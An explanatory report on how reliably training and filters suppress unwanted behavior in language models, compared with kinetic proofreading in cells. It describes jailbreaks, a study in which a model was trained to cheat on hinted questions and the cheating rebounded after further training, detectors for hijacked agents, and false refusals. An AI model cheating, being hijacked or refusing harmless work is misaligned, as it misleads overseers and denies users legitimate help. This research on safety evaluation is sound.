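# The cost of reliably suppressing unwanted behavior in trained systems

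## What does it mean to suppress a behavior reliably?

In work on artificial intelligence, suppressing a behavior means changing a trained system so that it does something unwanted less often, such as explaining how to commit a crime or writing a security hole into a program. Suppression is reliable when the behavior stays rare in all the circumstances the developer cares about. How rare it must be depends on how heavily people use the system. A system that answers a billion requests and fails once in a million fails a thousand times, which is why Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, treat even one-in-a-million failures as a large risk. A first large cut in the failure rate is often easy to make, but it is harder to say what each further cut requires.

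### How training lowers a probability

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which produce text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. A network computes the probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually start with pretraining, in which they feed the network a vast and varied body of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text, including unwanted kinds.

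Fine-tuning comes next and takes less computing power. In supervised fine-tuning, developers provide examples of good answers and adjust the weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scoring procedure, often built from human preferences, rates them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers may then add a filter, which is separate software that blocks harmful requests or answers.

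Fine-tuning shifts probability among a model's possible outputs without removing any of them. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving because the fine-tuned model can still produce anything the base model could, even if less often. Read strictly, this is nearly trivial, because the standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. Since zero is unattainable, it is more useful to ask how small the probability of an unwanted behavior gets and how easily it rises again.

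Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model generates that answer during training, which partly determines how small the probability gets. As the model improves, it generates fewer bad answers, so training corrects the remaining ones less and less often. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers would probably never appear in a training run that sampled 100,000. Its probability may still fall indirectly, since corrections to one answer can affect similar ones, but this isn't guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues showed this slowdown in a case small enough to compute exactly, with a tiny model, a single four-word prompt, two tokens of output and a list of bad outputs made up mostly of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the total probability of a bad output quickly at first, and then hardly at all.

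Training can suppress a behavior without removing the components that promote it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers located internal components that promote toxic language, then trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The components survived, but training had added offsets across the network that bypassed them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that if fine-tuning makes mainly shallow edits, someone may be able to undo harmlessness training with little effort.

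He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, measured how much a suppressed behavior returns after further training. They first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat by giving the wrong option whenever a hint in a multiple-choice question named it. The hint flipped 70.3% of the answers that the model otherwise got right. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 corrected examples reduced this to 5.9%, but training on 2,000 examples of cheating then raised it to 35.5%. In a separate test, they trained the suppressed model on 6,000 reasoning exercises unrelated to hints, and the rate still rose to 11.1%. This smaller rebound is more telling because the exercises didn't teach cheating. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same exercises raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

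Removal is therefore a matter of degree, which we can measure by how much work it takes to restore what was removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this for medical knowledge in *DETER*. They filtered the pretraining text and, during pretraining, also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted material. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

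### Failure rates and their cases

A failure rate is the share of cases in which the unwanted behavior occurs, and it means little until somebody states which cases. When a model does what it should have refused or avoided, the failure is harmful compliance. The opposite error is a false refusal, or over-refusal: the model, or a filter around it, declines a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two rates as conditional probabilities:

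harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

false refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

The two rates have different denominators. A developer can't predict from either one how many failures will occur in a day of real use, because that depends on the mix of requests.

A failure rate also depends on which inputs are counted. The average-case rate covers ordinary use, while the worst-case rate covers inputs chosen to cause failure, such as jailbreaks, which are designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. The two rates can differ greatly. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves within a formal framework that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behavior, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Such prompts may be hard to find, but the theorem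 shows that a low average-case rate does not guarantee reliability against an adversary.

### Thresholds and base rates

Many filters score each request by how dangerous it looks and block it if the score passes a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since a novelist's blunt question about poisons may well outscore a poisoner's careful one. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more of both. Axelsson (1999) described the extreme case in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on break-ins to computer systems. A detector that labels every event an intrusion will catch every real one, but its false alarm rate will be 100%.

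The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve, reducing either misses or false alarms while increasing the other. A detector whose scores separate the two groups better has a higher curve, so it can reduce both errors at once.

A language model has no single setting that controls how readily it refuses, but researchers can approximate one by amplifying internal signals associated with refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger amplification made the model refuse more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further.

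A filter with low error rates can still flag mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore stops 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

Suppose the developer then lowers the threshold until the filter catches 99.9% of harmful requests, which raises the share of harmless requests it flags to 1%. The filter now stops about one more harmful request and about 9,000 more harmless ones. A better detector might catch the same 99.9% while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of harmless requests, or about 100. The developer would then get the extra safety with fewer false refusals, and any added cost would come from building or running the detector.

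The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and f matters far more than t. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false alarm rate and a detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

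The same arithmetic is a problem for present-day systems. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors meant to catch AI agents (models that act through software tools) following instructions planted by an attacker. One detector had an 88% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hijacked session above a randomly chosen clean one. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The eleven earlier evaluations they audited barely revealed this problem because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases.

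A false flag need not lead to a false refusal. The developer can instead send flagged requests to a slower, more careful check, which uses more computing. Trade-offs like this are common. Lowering the failure rate may cause more false refusals, require more computing (for more training, or for checks on every request), or reduce capability, when training against one behavior damages skills the developer wanted to keep. Testing also takes work, which is easy to forget. To learn that a behavior occurs less than once in a million cases, someone has to examine a great many cases.

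### The trade-off frontier

Suppressing a behavior can make a system worse in several ways, so comparing systems takes some care. A chart can show each system as a point, with false refusals on one axis and harmful compliance on the other. Some systems are inferior because another system does better on both measures. The systems that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other make up the trade-off frontier. Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in this way. Here are five of them, tested on a set of requests called OR-Bench.

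| Model | False refusals | Harmful compliance | Models in this table that do better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | none |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | Qwen-2.5-7B, Falcon-3-7B |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | Qwen-2.5-7B, Falcon-3-7B, Llama-3-8B |

Going from DeepSeek-R1-7B to Qwen-2.5-7B removes nearly all the harmful compliance and adds about half a percentage point of false refusals. Going from Qwen-2.5-7B to Falcon-3-7B removes the last 0.16 points of harmful compliance but adds almost nine points of false refusals. False refusals therefore seem to rise steeply as the last harmful compliance is removed, but this evidence is tentative. The models come from different developers, and another language model judged the answers. Verdicts on harmful compliance varied substantially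 with the choice of judge.

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). This is consistent with the threshold trade-off, because the trade-off holds along the curve of a single detector, and the 21 models are in effect 21 detectors of very uneven quality.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude and GPT models, on national security and public safety. None combined harmful compliance below 15% with false refusals below 2%. Results from existing systems show only what people have built so far, so this trade-off may reflect a real limit or just poor methods.

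In the cheating experiment, He and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The cheating rate fell to 1.3%, but accuracy on questions without hints also fell, from 46.8% to 40.8%. Their own method, PEARL, which starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering, brought cheating down to 1.6% with an accuracy of 49.7%. Most of the apparent six-point loss therefore came from the training method. Zhao and colleagues likewise improved the tradeoff for small models by training a second model to keep generating bad answers to correct, but each training step then took roughly twice the computing.

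Training can also miss strategies that are both safe and helpful, even when its data contains them. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models for safety, for helpfulness or for both, on simulated tasks that involve using tools. Safer results were generally less helpful, and a single line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Yet the training data contained simple strategies that scored well on both, in which the model gathered information with the tools and then offered the user clear options before acting. The line describes only one training method applied to four models, so the trade-off may not be general. Model size may also matter, since Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that training for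 helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the general test scores of small models but not of large ones.

An apparent floor in the rate of unwanted behavior may also be misleading. Dutt and colleagues let filters query the model an increasing number of times, and the rate of harmful answers fell, then leveled off above zero. But they identified harmful answers by keyword, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been harmless. Showing that the rate can't go lower would require an argument that also covers methods nobody has tried.

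### The comparison with molecules

Biophysicists have gone further toward such arguments for a similar problem. An enzyme must act on the right molecule, but some of the many similar wrong ones will also bind to it. Cells can reduce errors below the level that binding alone allows through kinetic proofreading, which uses energy to test a bound molecule again and release it if it is wrong. In AI systems too, extra checks use resources, and a strict check also rejects some of what it should have kept. But this similarity is not enough to show that results about enzymes apply to language models. The analogy could fail in at least two ways. First, a person who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request until something works, while a wrong molecule binds only as well as its chemistry allows. Second, a model's errors may not be independent. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests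 would together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated, but if both miss the same requests, the second filter adds nothing. Filters trained on similar data may well miss similar requests.

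## How do cells make molecular errors rarer than binding alone allows?

A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids into a chain in the order its genes specify. Messenger RNA carries a copy of the gene in three-letter units called codons. A large molecular machine, the ribosome, moves along the messenger RNA and adds one amino acid for each codon. Molecules called transfer RNAs, or tRNAs, bring the amino acids, and each tRNA has three letters that pair with a matching codon. Most errors arise when a tRNA that matches only partly stays on the ribosome long enough for its amino acid to join the chain.

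### Error rates and binding energies

Estimates of how often cells misread a codon vary. *A comprehensive analysis of translational misdecoding pattern* (2023) puts the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million codons, depending on the codon and the tRNA. *Translational Fidelity during Bacterial Stresses and Host Interactions* (2023) gives a commonly quoted average of 1 in 10,000. But *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* (2026) gives an average of about 1 in 1,000 for *E. coli*, and cites a model in which 20% to 23% of new proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid.

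Cells copy DNA more accurately than they transcribe it into messenger RNA. In human cells, the enzyme that makes messenger RNA errs about 4.7 times per million letters, as measured in *Evolutionary conservation of the fidelity of transcription* (2023). DNA copying has an error rate between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 billion, according to Ehrenberg and Blomberg's *Thermodynamic constraints on kinetic proofreading in biosynthetic pathways* (1980).

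These rates are puzzling because right and wrong molecules bind almost equally well. Physicists measure binding energies in units of kT, roughly the energy of random thermal motion at temperature T. If a wrong molecule binds Δ kT more weakly than the right one and both are equally common, then at equilibrium the binding site holds the wrong molecule exp(−Δ) times as often as the right one. Each tenfold cut in errors therefore requires another 2.3 kT of difference in binding energy.

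Biocircuits' *Kinetic proofreading*, a chapter of an online course, calculates the difference in binding energy between right and wrong tRNAs that the ribosome would need if it relied on binding alone. With 20 wrong tRNAs for every right one, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a difference of about 12 kT. A tRNA on a mismatched codon may form only one fewer hydrogen bond, a difference of about 2 kT. At 2 kT, wrong amino acids would outnumber right ones by nearly three to one.

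Koslover, Lin and Phillips (2025) give a less pessimistic estimate in *Many will enter, few will win*. They count only the wrong tRNAs that match well enough to get past the early steps, about four for every right one, and infer from measured reaction rates that the binding step distinguishes right from wrong by about 4 kT. Binding alone would then let in about 7 wrong amino acids for every 100 right ones. That is still far too many, because fewer than one in a billion proteins of 300 amino acids would be free of errors. For even half of them to be error-free, the error rate must be below about 0.2%.

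### A second chance to fall off

The physicist John Hopfield (1974), in *Kinetic Proofreading*, proposed a way for cells to make fewer errors than binding alone allows, and the biologist Jacques Ninio independently published another version in 1975. Ninio had earlier examined, in *A Semi quantitative Treatment* (1974), whether small changes in the speed of the ribosome's steps could explain the unusual behavior of bacteria with mutant ribosomes. Ninio's 1975 scheme arranges the reactions a little differently from Hopfield's, but Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues (1976), in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle*, call the two identical in mathematical principle.

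The idea is to use the same small difference more than once, by making the molecules that pass the binding test take a second one. The hard part is making the second test count. Hopfield's scheme, applied to the ribosome and simplified, has four steps:

1. A tRNA binds to the ribosome, together with a helper protein that carries GTP, a small molecule that cells use as fuel. A wrong tRNA usually falls off again at this point, and no fuel is lost.
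2. If the tRNA stays, the helper protein splits the GTP. This reaction, called hydrolysis, releases energy and puts the ribosome and tRNA into a high-energy state. It almost never runs backward.
3. The tRNA can now fall off a second time, and a wrong one does so much faster than a right one. To return, it has to start again at step 1 with fresh GTP. Such a round is a futile cycle, because it spends energy and yields no product.
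4. If the tRNA stays on, the ribosome joins its amino acid to the growing protein. This step is also irreversible in practice.

Step 2 must run one way. If every step before the last ran freely in both directions, the system would settle close to equilibrium, where the ratio of wrong to right molecules in any state depends only on the energies of that state. Wrong tRNAs would fall out of the high-energy state, but others would come in through the same exit and replace them. Ehrenberg and Blomberg proved more generally that without a source of energy, no number of extra steps or exits can make an enzyme more selective than its best single step could be.

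GTP changes this by making tRNAs move mostly in one direction. Nearly all of them now enter the high-energy state through the binding step, which has already removed most of the wrong ones, and those that fall off leave through the exit without coming back. The second round of losses therefore multiplies the effect of the first. A lecture note by the Neher Lab (2017) describes the same effect as a delay, in which the second step makes product form only gradually and so gives wrong complexes more time to break up.

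The energy from GTP drives the process in one direction but does not by itself distinguish correct tRNAs from incorrect ones. In the simplified model, the helper protein splits GTP equally fast for both kinds of tRNA. Cao and Liang (2024), in *Stochastic thermodynamics for biological functions*, give the physical rule that explains why direction requires energy. The ratio of a step's forward rate to its backward rate grows exponentially with the entropy the step produces in its surroundings. A step that runs forward a million times as fast as backward must therefore dissipate about 14 kT.

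But more driving doesn't always reduce errors. Koslover and colleagues also solved a version of the model in which hydrolysis and release can run backward. When the driving is too weak, most tRNAs reach the high-energy state through the exit and so skip the binding test. When it is too strong, hydrolysis happens so quickly that wrong tRNAs have no time to fall off first. In either case, only one of the two tests reduces errors, and with the values they estimate for the ribosome, the error rate could then fall no lower than about 1 in 750.

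### Counting the fuel

If an enzyme proofreads, making a wrong product should use far more fuel than making a right one. Hopfield and colleagues tested this unusual prediction on a step before the ribosome, in which an enzyme loads a tRNA with its amino acid. The enzyme that loads isoleucine has to reject valine, which has a very similar shape. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had argued that an enzyme could not easily keep such errors below a few percent.

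This enzyme uses ATP, another fuel molecule. If it did no proofreading, it would use one ATP per loaded tRNA, whichever amino acid it loaded. If it discarded most of the valine after using the ATP, it would use many ATPs for each tRNA it loaded with valine. The enzyme also strips amino acids from tRNAs it has already loaded, and reloading those tRNAs would have raised the ATP count, so the researchers added a protein that binds loaded tRNAs tightly and protects them.

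They found that the enzyme used 1.5 ATP for each tRNA loaded with isoleucine and 270 for each one loaded with valine. So two thirds of the isoleucine that reached the high-energy state became product, but only 1 in 270 of the valine did. Proofreading had cut errors by a factor of 180. Earlier measurements had shown that the initial binding step favors isoleucine by a factor of about 100, so the overall error rate was about 1 in 18,000. The real reaction has more steps than the model, but a scheme with no exit after the energy is used can't produce such a large difference in ATP use.

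If valine and isoleucine are equally common, the enzyme makes one wrong product for every 18,000 right ones, so the 270 ATP it uses on valine per wrong product comes to only about 0.015 ATP per right product. It uses much more, about 0.5 ATP per right product, on isoleucine that it activates and then discards.

For the ribosome, the evidence has built up over decades. *Geometric alignment of aminoacyl-tRNA relative to catalytic centers of the ribosome* (2023) cites support from crystal structures, fast reaction measurements and single-molecule observations. Human ribosomes read codons more slowly than bacterial ones, and *mRNA decoding in human is kinetically and structurally distinct from bacteria* (2023) traces the difference mainly to slower proofreading after hydrolysis.

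### What each level of accuracy costs

Koslover and colleagues worked out how many futile cycles the ribosome needs for a given accuracy. Let g be the number of wrong tRNAs for each right one. Let Δ1 be the energy difference between right and wrong at the binding step, and Δ2 the difference at the proofreading step, both in units of kT. The error rate f is the number of wrong amino acids that enter proteins for each right one. Without proofreading it would be

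f_p = g·exp(−Δ1)

In the high-energy state, a right tRNA falls off at some rate u, and a wrong one at the higher rate u·exp(Δ2). The ribosome adds the amino acid of either at rate p. A right tRNA therefore gets through with probability p/(p + u), and a wrong one with probability p/(p + u·exp(Δ2)). Multiplying f_p by the ratio of these two probabilities gives the error rate with proofreading:

f = f_p·(p + u)/(p + u·exp(Δ2))

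The ratio u/p measures how strict the proofreading is. If u is tiny, nearly everything gets through and the error rate stays at f_p. As u grows much larger than p, the error rate approaches

f_min = g·exp(−Δ1−Δ2)

This is the error floor, the lowest error rate that the mechanism can approach, whatever it spends. The average number of futile cycles per amino acid added is

n = [(f_p − f)/(f − f_min)]·[(f_min + f·f_p)/(f_p + f·f_p)]

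These formulas assume that hydrolysis is slow compared with unbinding, so that the binding step has time to distinguish right molecules from wrong ones. As the error rate f approaches its floor f_min, the term f − f_min in the denominator shrinks to zero, so the number of futile cycles grows without limit.

For the ribosome, Koslover and colleagues estimate that g is about 4, Δ1 about 4 and Δ2 about 8. These values give f_p ≈ 0.073, or about 1 error in 14, and f_min ≈ 0.000025, or about 1 in 41,000. The table shows what it takes to reach several error rates in between. Its last column is calculated from the ratio u/p that each error rate requires.

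| Error rate | Futile cycles per amino acid added | Right tRNAs discarded at the proofreading step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.42 | 25% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 4.9 | 82% |
| 2.5 in 100,000 | 62 | 98% |

Every amino acid also needs one successful hydrolysis, so going from 1 error in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises total GTP use per amino acid by only a third, from about 1.06 to 1.42. Going from 3 errors in 100,000 to 2.5 removes only a sixth of the errors but multiplies GTP use by more than ten.

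The last column shows how the fuel is used. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the proofreading step discards nearly all the wrong tRNAs and keeps nearly all the right ones, so the number of futile cycles is close to the number of wrong tRNAs that arrive, about 0.07 for each right one. Stricter proofreading at this point takes little extra fuel, because it mostly catches the few wrong tRNAs that would still have got through. But catching the last of them requires release so fast that right tRNAs nearly always fall off too. Near the error floor, the ribosome would use almost all its fuel on right tRNAs that it has to bind again and again.

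Ehrenberg and Blomberg reached the same conclusion with a more general model. An enzyme built for the highest possible accuracy would dissipate infinite energy per product, breaking down fuel while making almost nothing. Real ribosomes seem to operate far from this limit. Koslover and colleagues used measured reaction rates to estimate about 0.1 futile cycles and an error rate roughly ten times the minimum, perhaps because greater accuracy would also slow the ribosome.

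These figures depend on a simplified model that treats each encounter between a ribosome and a tRNA as independent of earlier ones. *Single-Molecule Studies of Cognate and Near-Cognate Elongation* (2024) reports signs that a ribosome does not simply return to its original state after rejecting a near-match. If one rejection affects the next attempt, the true number of futile cycles could differ from the formula's estimate.

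### Why the free test comes first

Binding uses no fuel, and it greatly reduces the fuel that proofreading needs. With the ribosome's estimated values, about 93% of the tRNAs that reach the high-energy state are already correct, so the step that uses GTP rarely has to remove a wrong one. Koslover and colleagues compare this to a club where a sign on the outer door turns away most people who don't belong, leaving fewer identities to check at the inner door.

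Suppose that binding did not distinguish right tRNAs from wrong ones, and only the proofreading step did (Δ1 = 0 and Δ2 = 12). The floor would be the same, but an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4.1 futile cycles per amino acid instead of 0.1, because four wrong tRNAs would reach the energy-consuming step for every right one. AI developers use a similar first filter to reduce computation when they send only flagged requests to a slower check.

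Measurements confirm that binding removes most of the wrong tRNAs. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* (2025) reports that tRNAs with more than one mismatched letter, and most of those with a single mismatch, leave before hydrolysis. According to *RNA Cis-Elements Involved in Animal Virus Stop Codon Readthrough* (2026), experiments on bacterial and human ribosomes support early rejection of near-matches.

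Proofreading can also make up for a weak binding step. *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs* (2016) examined mismatches that the binding step rejects poorly, including some that had looked catastrophic when researchers measured that step alone. With proofreading, these mismatches had error rates below 1 in 2,000, the usual figure for living cells.

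### Adding more checks

A cell can lower the floor itself by adding a third check after another one-way step. If the energy difference at that check is Δ3, the floor becomes g·exp(−Δ1−Δ2−Δ3). With the ribosome's values and a Δ3 of 4, it would fall from about 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 2.2 million.

Extra checks can also let a cell reach a given accuracy while discarding fewer right molecules, because each check can be more lenient. In an invented example, wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones at every check, and the cell needs to cut errors 90-fold. A single check would have to discard 90% of the right molecules to do this. Two checks in a row, each cutting errors about 9.5-fold, would together discard only 16%.

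Ehrenberg and Blomberg found the same pattern with values close to those for loading amino acids onto tRNAs. They assumed that a single step could favor the right molecule by at most a factor of 50, and required an error rate of 1 in 50,000. An enzyme with one check after the energy-spending step was close to its limit and wasted much ATP. With ten checks, energy use was near its minimum and the enzyme discarded only 3% of the right amino acids. Most of the saving came from the first few added checks. Energy use was lowest when every check discarded the same share of the molecules that reached it.

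Cells use several layers of error checking. Rubio Gomez and Ibba (2020), in *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases*, describe how some of the enzymes that load tRNAs have a separate site that removes wrong amino acids, and how other proteins do the same job independently, all before the ribosome does its own testing. *Transcriptional accuracy modeling suggests two-step proofreading by RNA polymerase* (2017) argues from experiments that the enzyme that makes messenger RNA proofreads twice. In the immune system, a T cell responds only after its receptor goes through a series of chemical changes, all of which require the target molecule to stay bound. The body's own molecules usually fall off before the series is complete. Biocircuits puts the resulting error rate below 1 in a million.

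Many of the enzymes that copy DNA can also cut off a letter they have just added, which lets them correct mistakes. *An induced-fit kinetic mechanism for DNA replication fidelity* (1991) studied a viral enzyme that had lost this ability. The enzyme still favored right letters over wrong ones by a factor of 100,000 to a million. That is at least a hundred times less accurate than the figure Hopfield and colleagues give for DNA copying before any later repair, which is about 1 error in 100 million to 1 in a billion. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different organisms, but it suggests how much the cutting step contributes.

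Adding checks can't lower the error rate indefinitely, because the accuracy of proofreading is limited by how far the cell keeps GTP above its equilibrium level with its breakdown products. The exit at each check is one-way only while GTP is far above that level. Once the checks have made wrong molecules rare enough in the high-energy states, GTP can no longer drive the flow outward, and wrong molecules start to come in through the exits. *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club* (2017) cites an estimate that bacteria keep GTP about a billion times above its equilibrium level.

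## Must molecular accuracy cost speed and energy?

Near an enzyme's minimum error rate, greater accuracy takes much more time and energy, because proofreading uses energy and discards some of the right molecules. Farther from that minimum, the effect depends on which reaction step changes, and some changes make an enzyme faster, more accurate and more energy-efficient at once. Calculations for two well-studied enzymes suggest that evolution has already achieved most of the gain from one such change.

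### Why accuracy takes time and energy

The simplest way to tell a tightly bound molecule from a loosely bound one is to wait and see which falls off. In *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* (Cui and Mehta, 2018), a foreign molecule stays on the modeled T cell's receptor for about 10 seconds on average, and one of the body's own molecules for about 1 second. If the cell responded to any molecule still bound after a delay of 2.6 seconds, it would be ten times as likely to respond to a foreign molecule as to one of the body's own, but it would miss 23% of foreign molecules. A delay of 10.2 seconds would make it 10,000 times as likely, but it would miss 64%. *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading* analyzes delays of this kind and finds that in DNA copying, a longer delay improves accuracy exponentially but always slows copying.

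Slow forward steps act like a delay because they give wrong molecules more time to leave. Murugan, Huse and Leibler showed in *Speed, dissipation, and error in kinetic proofreading* (2012) that, in the standard models, an enzyme reaches its lowest error rate only if these steps are arbitrarily slow. They also found that in large proofreading networks, a somewhat higher error rate allowed an exponential gain in speed.

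Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti (2022), in *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading*, computed the trade-off frontier between speed, error and energy for a version of Hopfield's scheme with several checks. Let x be the amount by which the error rate exceeds its floor, as a fraction of the floor, and let N be the number of intermediate states a molecule passes through. Close to the floor, their numerical results follow

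speed ∝ x^N

energy per product ∝ x^(1−N)

With two intermediate states, as in Hopfield's original scheme, halving the error above the minimum cuts the speed to a quarter and doubles the energy. With five, it cuts the speed to 1/32 and multiplies the energy by 16. Extra states still improved the frontier as a whole, because they lower the minimum error.

All of this concerns particular reaction schemes, and a different scheme might escape the cost. The second law of thermodynamics allows a more general statement. Sartori and Pigolotti (2015), in *Thermodynamics of Error Correction*, used it to show that when proofreading removes errors, the error rate can't fall below

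η_eq·exp(−W/kT)

Here η_eq is the error rate close to equilibrium, and W is the energy that drives the proofreading, whether the cell uses it to add a letter or to remove one. The bound holds whatever the details of the copying machinery, but it is very loose. One GTP supplies about 20 kT, enough in principle to cut errors roughly a billionfold, and real enzymes come nowhere near that. The second law therefore implies that improving accuracy takes energy, but it doesn't explain why any particular enzyme makes as many errors as it does.

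### What real enzymes give up

The most direct evidence for a trade-off comes from bacteria whose ribosomes are too accurate. In *Hyper-accurate ribosomes inhibit growth*, Ruusala, Andersson and colleagues (1984) compared normal bacteria with mutants whose ribosomes proofread much more strictly. The mutants made fewer errors but translated more slowly, and one type grew only about half as fast as normal bacteria. When the researchers gave this type streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes ribosomes less accurate, its growth and translation rates roughly doubled and its errors increased sharply. This recovery suggests that excessive proofreading, rather than some unrelated effect of the mutation, slowed these bacteria.

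Selecting for speed can also reduce accuracy. Schrock, Parsawar and colleagues (2025), in *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed*, engineered *Salmonella* so that slow translation of a particular pair of codons would kill the cells on a sugary medium. One surviving mutant had a single changed letter in a tRNA that carries leucine. It was faster at translating every tested pair that included the codon UCA, but it also inserted leucine more often at UCA, which codes for serine. Part of the speed gain may come from the wrong tRNA filling a position that the right one fills slowly.

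Ordinary ribosomes seem to favor speed. In *Elucidating interplay of speed and accuracy in biological error correction*, Banerjee, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2017) used measured reaction rates to calculate how speed and error would change if individual steps ran faster or slower. They found that the ribosome works near its top speed and makes errors at roughly ten times the lowest possible rate. Koslover and colleagues estimate a similar error rate. This would be expected if natural selection rewarded fast growth and acted against errors only when they became frequent enough to do harm. *Rate and accuracy*, a review of bacterial protein synthesis, likewise argues that the ribosome's binding site evolved to distinguish tRNAs as well as possible, while the rate at which the ribosome discards them evolved to maximize growth.

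Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2022), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, derived the least proofreading energy that an enzyme needs for a given error rate and compared it with what three enzymes use. The DNA polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, uses only 4.3% more than this minimum. It could cut its errors from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion, but it would then run about one futile cycle for every letter it added, roughly doubling the energy needed to copy DNA.

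The enzyme that loads isoleucine onto tRNA uses 2.6 times the minimum energy for proofreading. Because proofreading is a small part of its energy use, its total energy use per loaded tRNA is less than 20% above the optimum. To eliminate that excess, the enzyme would have to activate amino acids more slowly.

Yu and colleagues' model of the ribosome allows right and wrong tRNAs to react at different rates at every step, not only when they fall off. In this model, the ribosome could in theory reach its actual error rate without proofreading, but the last step, in which the tRNA settles into place and its amino acid joins the chain, would have to run 700 times slower. Speeding up the earlier steps couldn't make up for this, because tRNAs already arrive almost as fast as diffusion can bring them. The ribosome instead uses fuel to proofread, which makes translation about 20 times more accurate.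 Reaching the same accuracy without proofreading would take so long that the bacterium could hardly grow.

### Changes that improve everything at once

So far the evidence favors a trade-off, but most of it comes from enzymes that evolution has tuned for billions of years. Yang and Dill (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, argue that speed, error and energy use conflict only when an enzyme reaches the limits of its kinetic capacity, meaning how often molecules can cross each reaction step in either direction. A correct molecule uses up a crossing of the binding step whether the enzyme turns it into product or later discards it. If the enzyme is already using every crossing, more proofreading leaves fewer for making product. But if many correct molecules bind and then drop off again, the enzyme has spare capacity, and improving one measure need not worsen another.

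Yang and Dill calculated a path for the T7 polymerase along which speed rose while error and energy use both fell. Some steps reached their capacity, and each time Yang and Dill raised that limit tenfold and continued. The calculation therefore shows that the mathematics of proofreading permits such improvements, but not that any real protein could achieve them.

They also found a simpler route that changes only one energy barrier. An energy barrier is the energy molecules need to react, so a higher barrier makes the reaction slower. Yang and Dill calculated the effect of changing each barrier in the T7 polymerase and in the ribosome of *E. coli*. Most changes that increased speed also increased energy use. Making it easier to incorporate wrong molecules increased both error and energy use. But in both enzymes, a higher barrier to discarding the *right* molecule increased speed and reduced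 both error and energy use.

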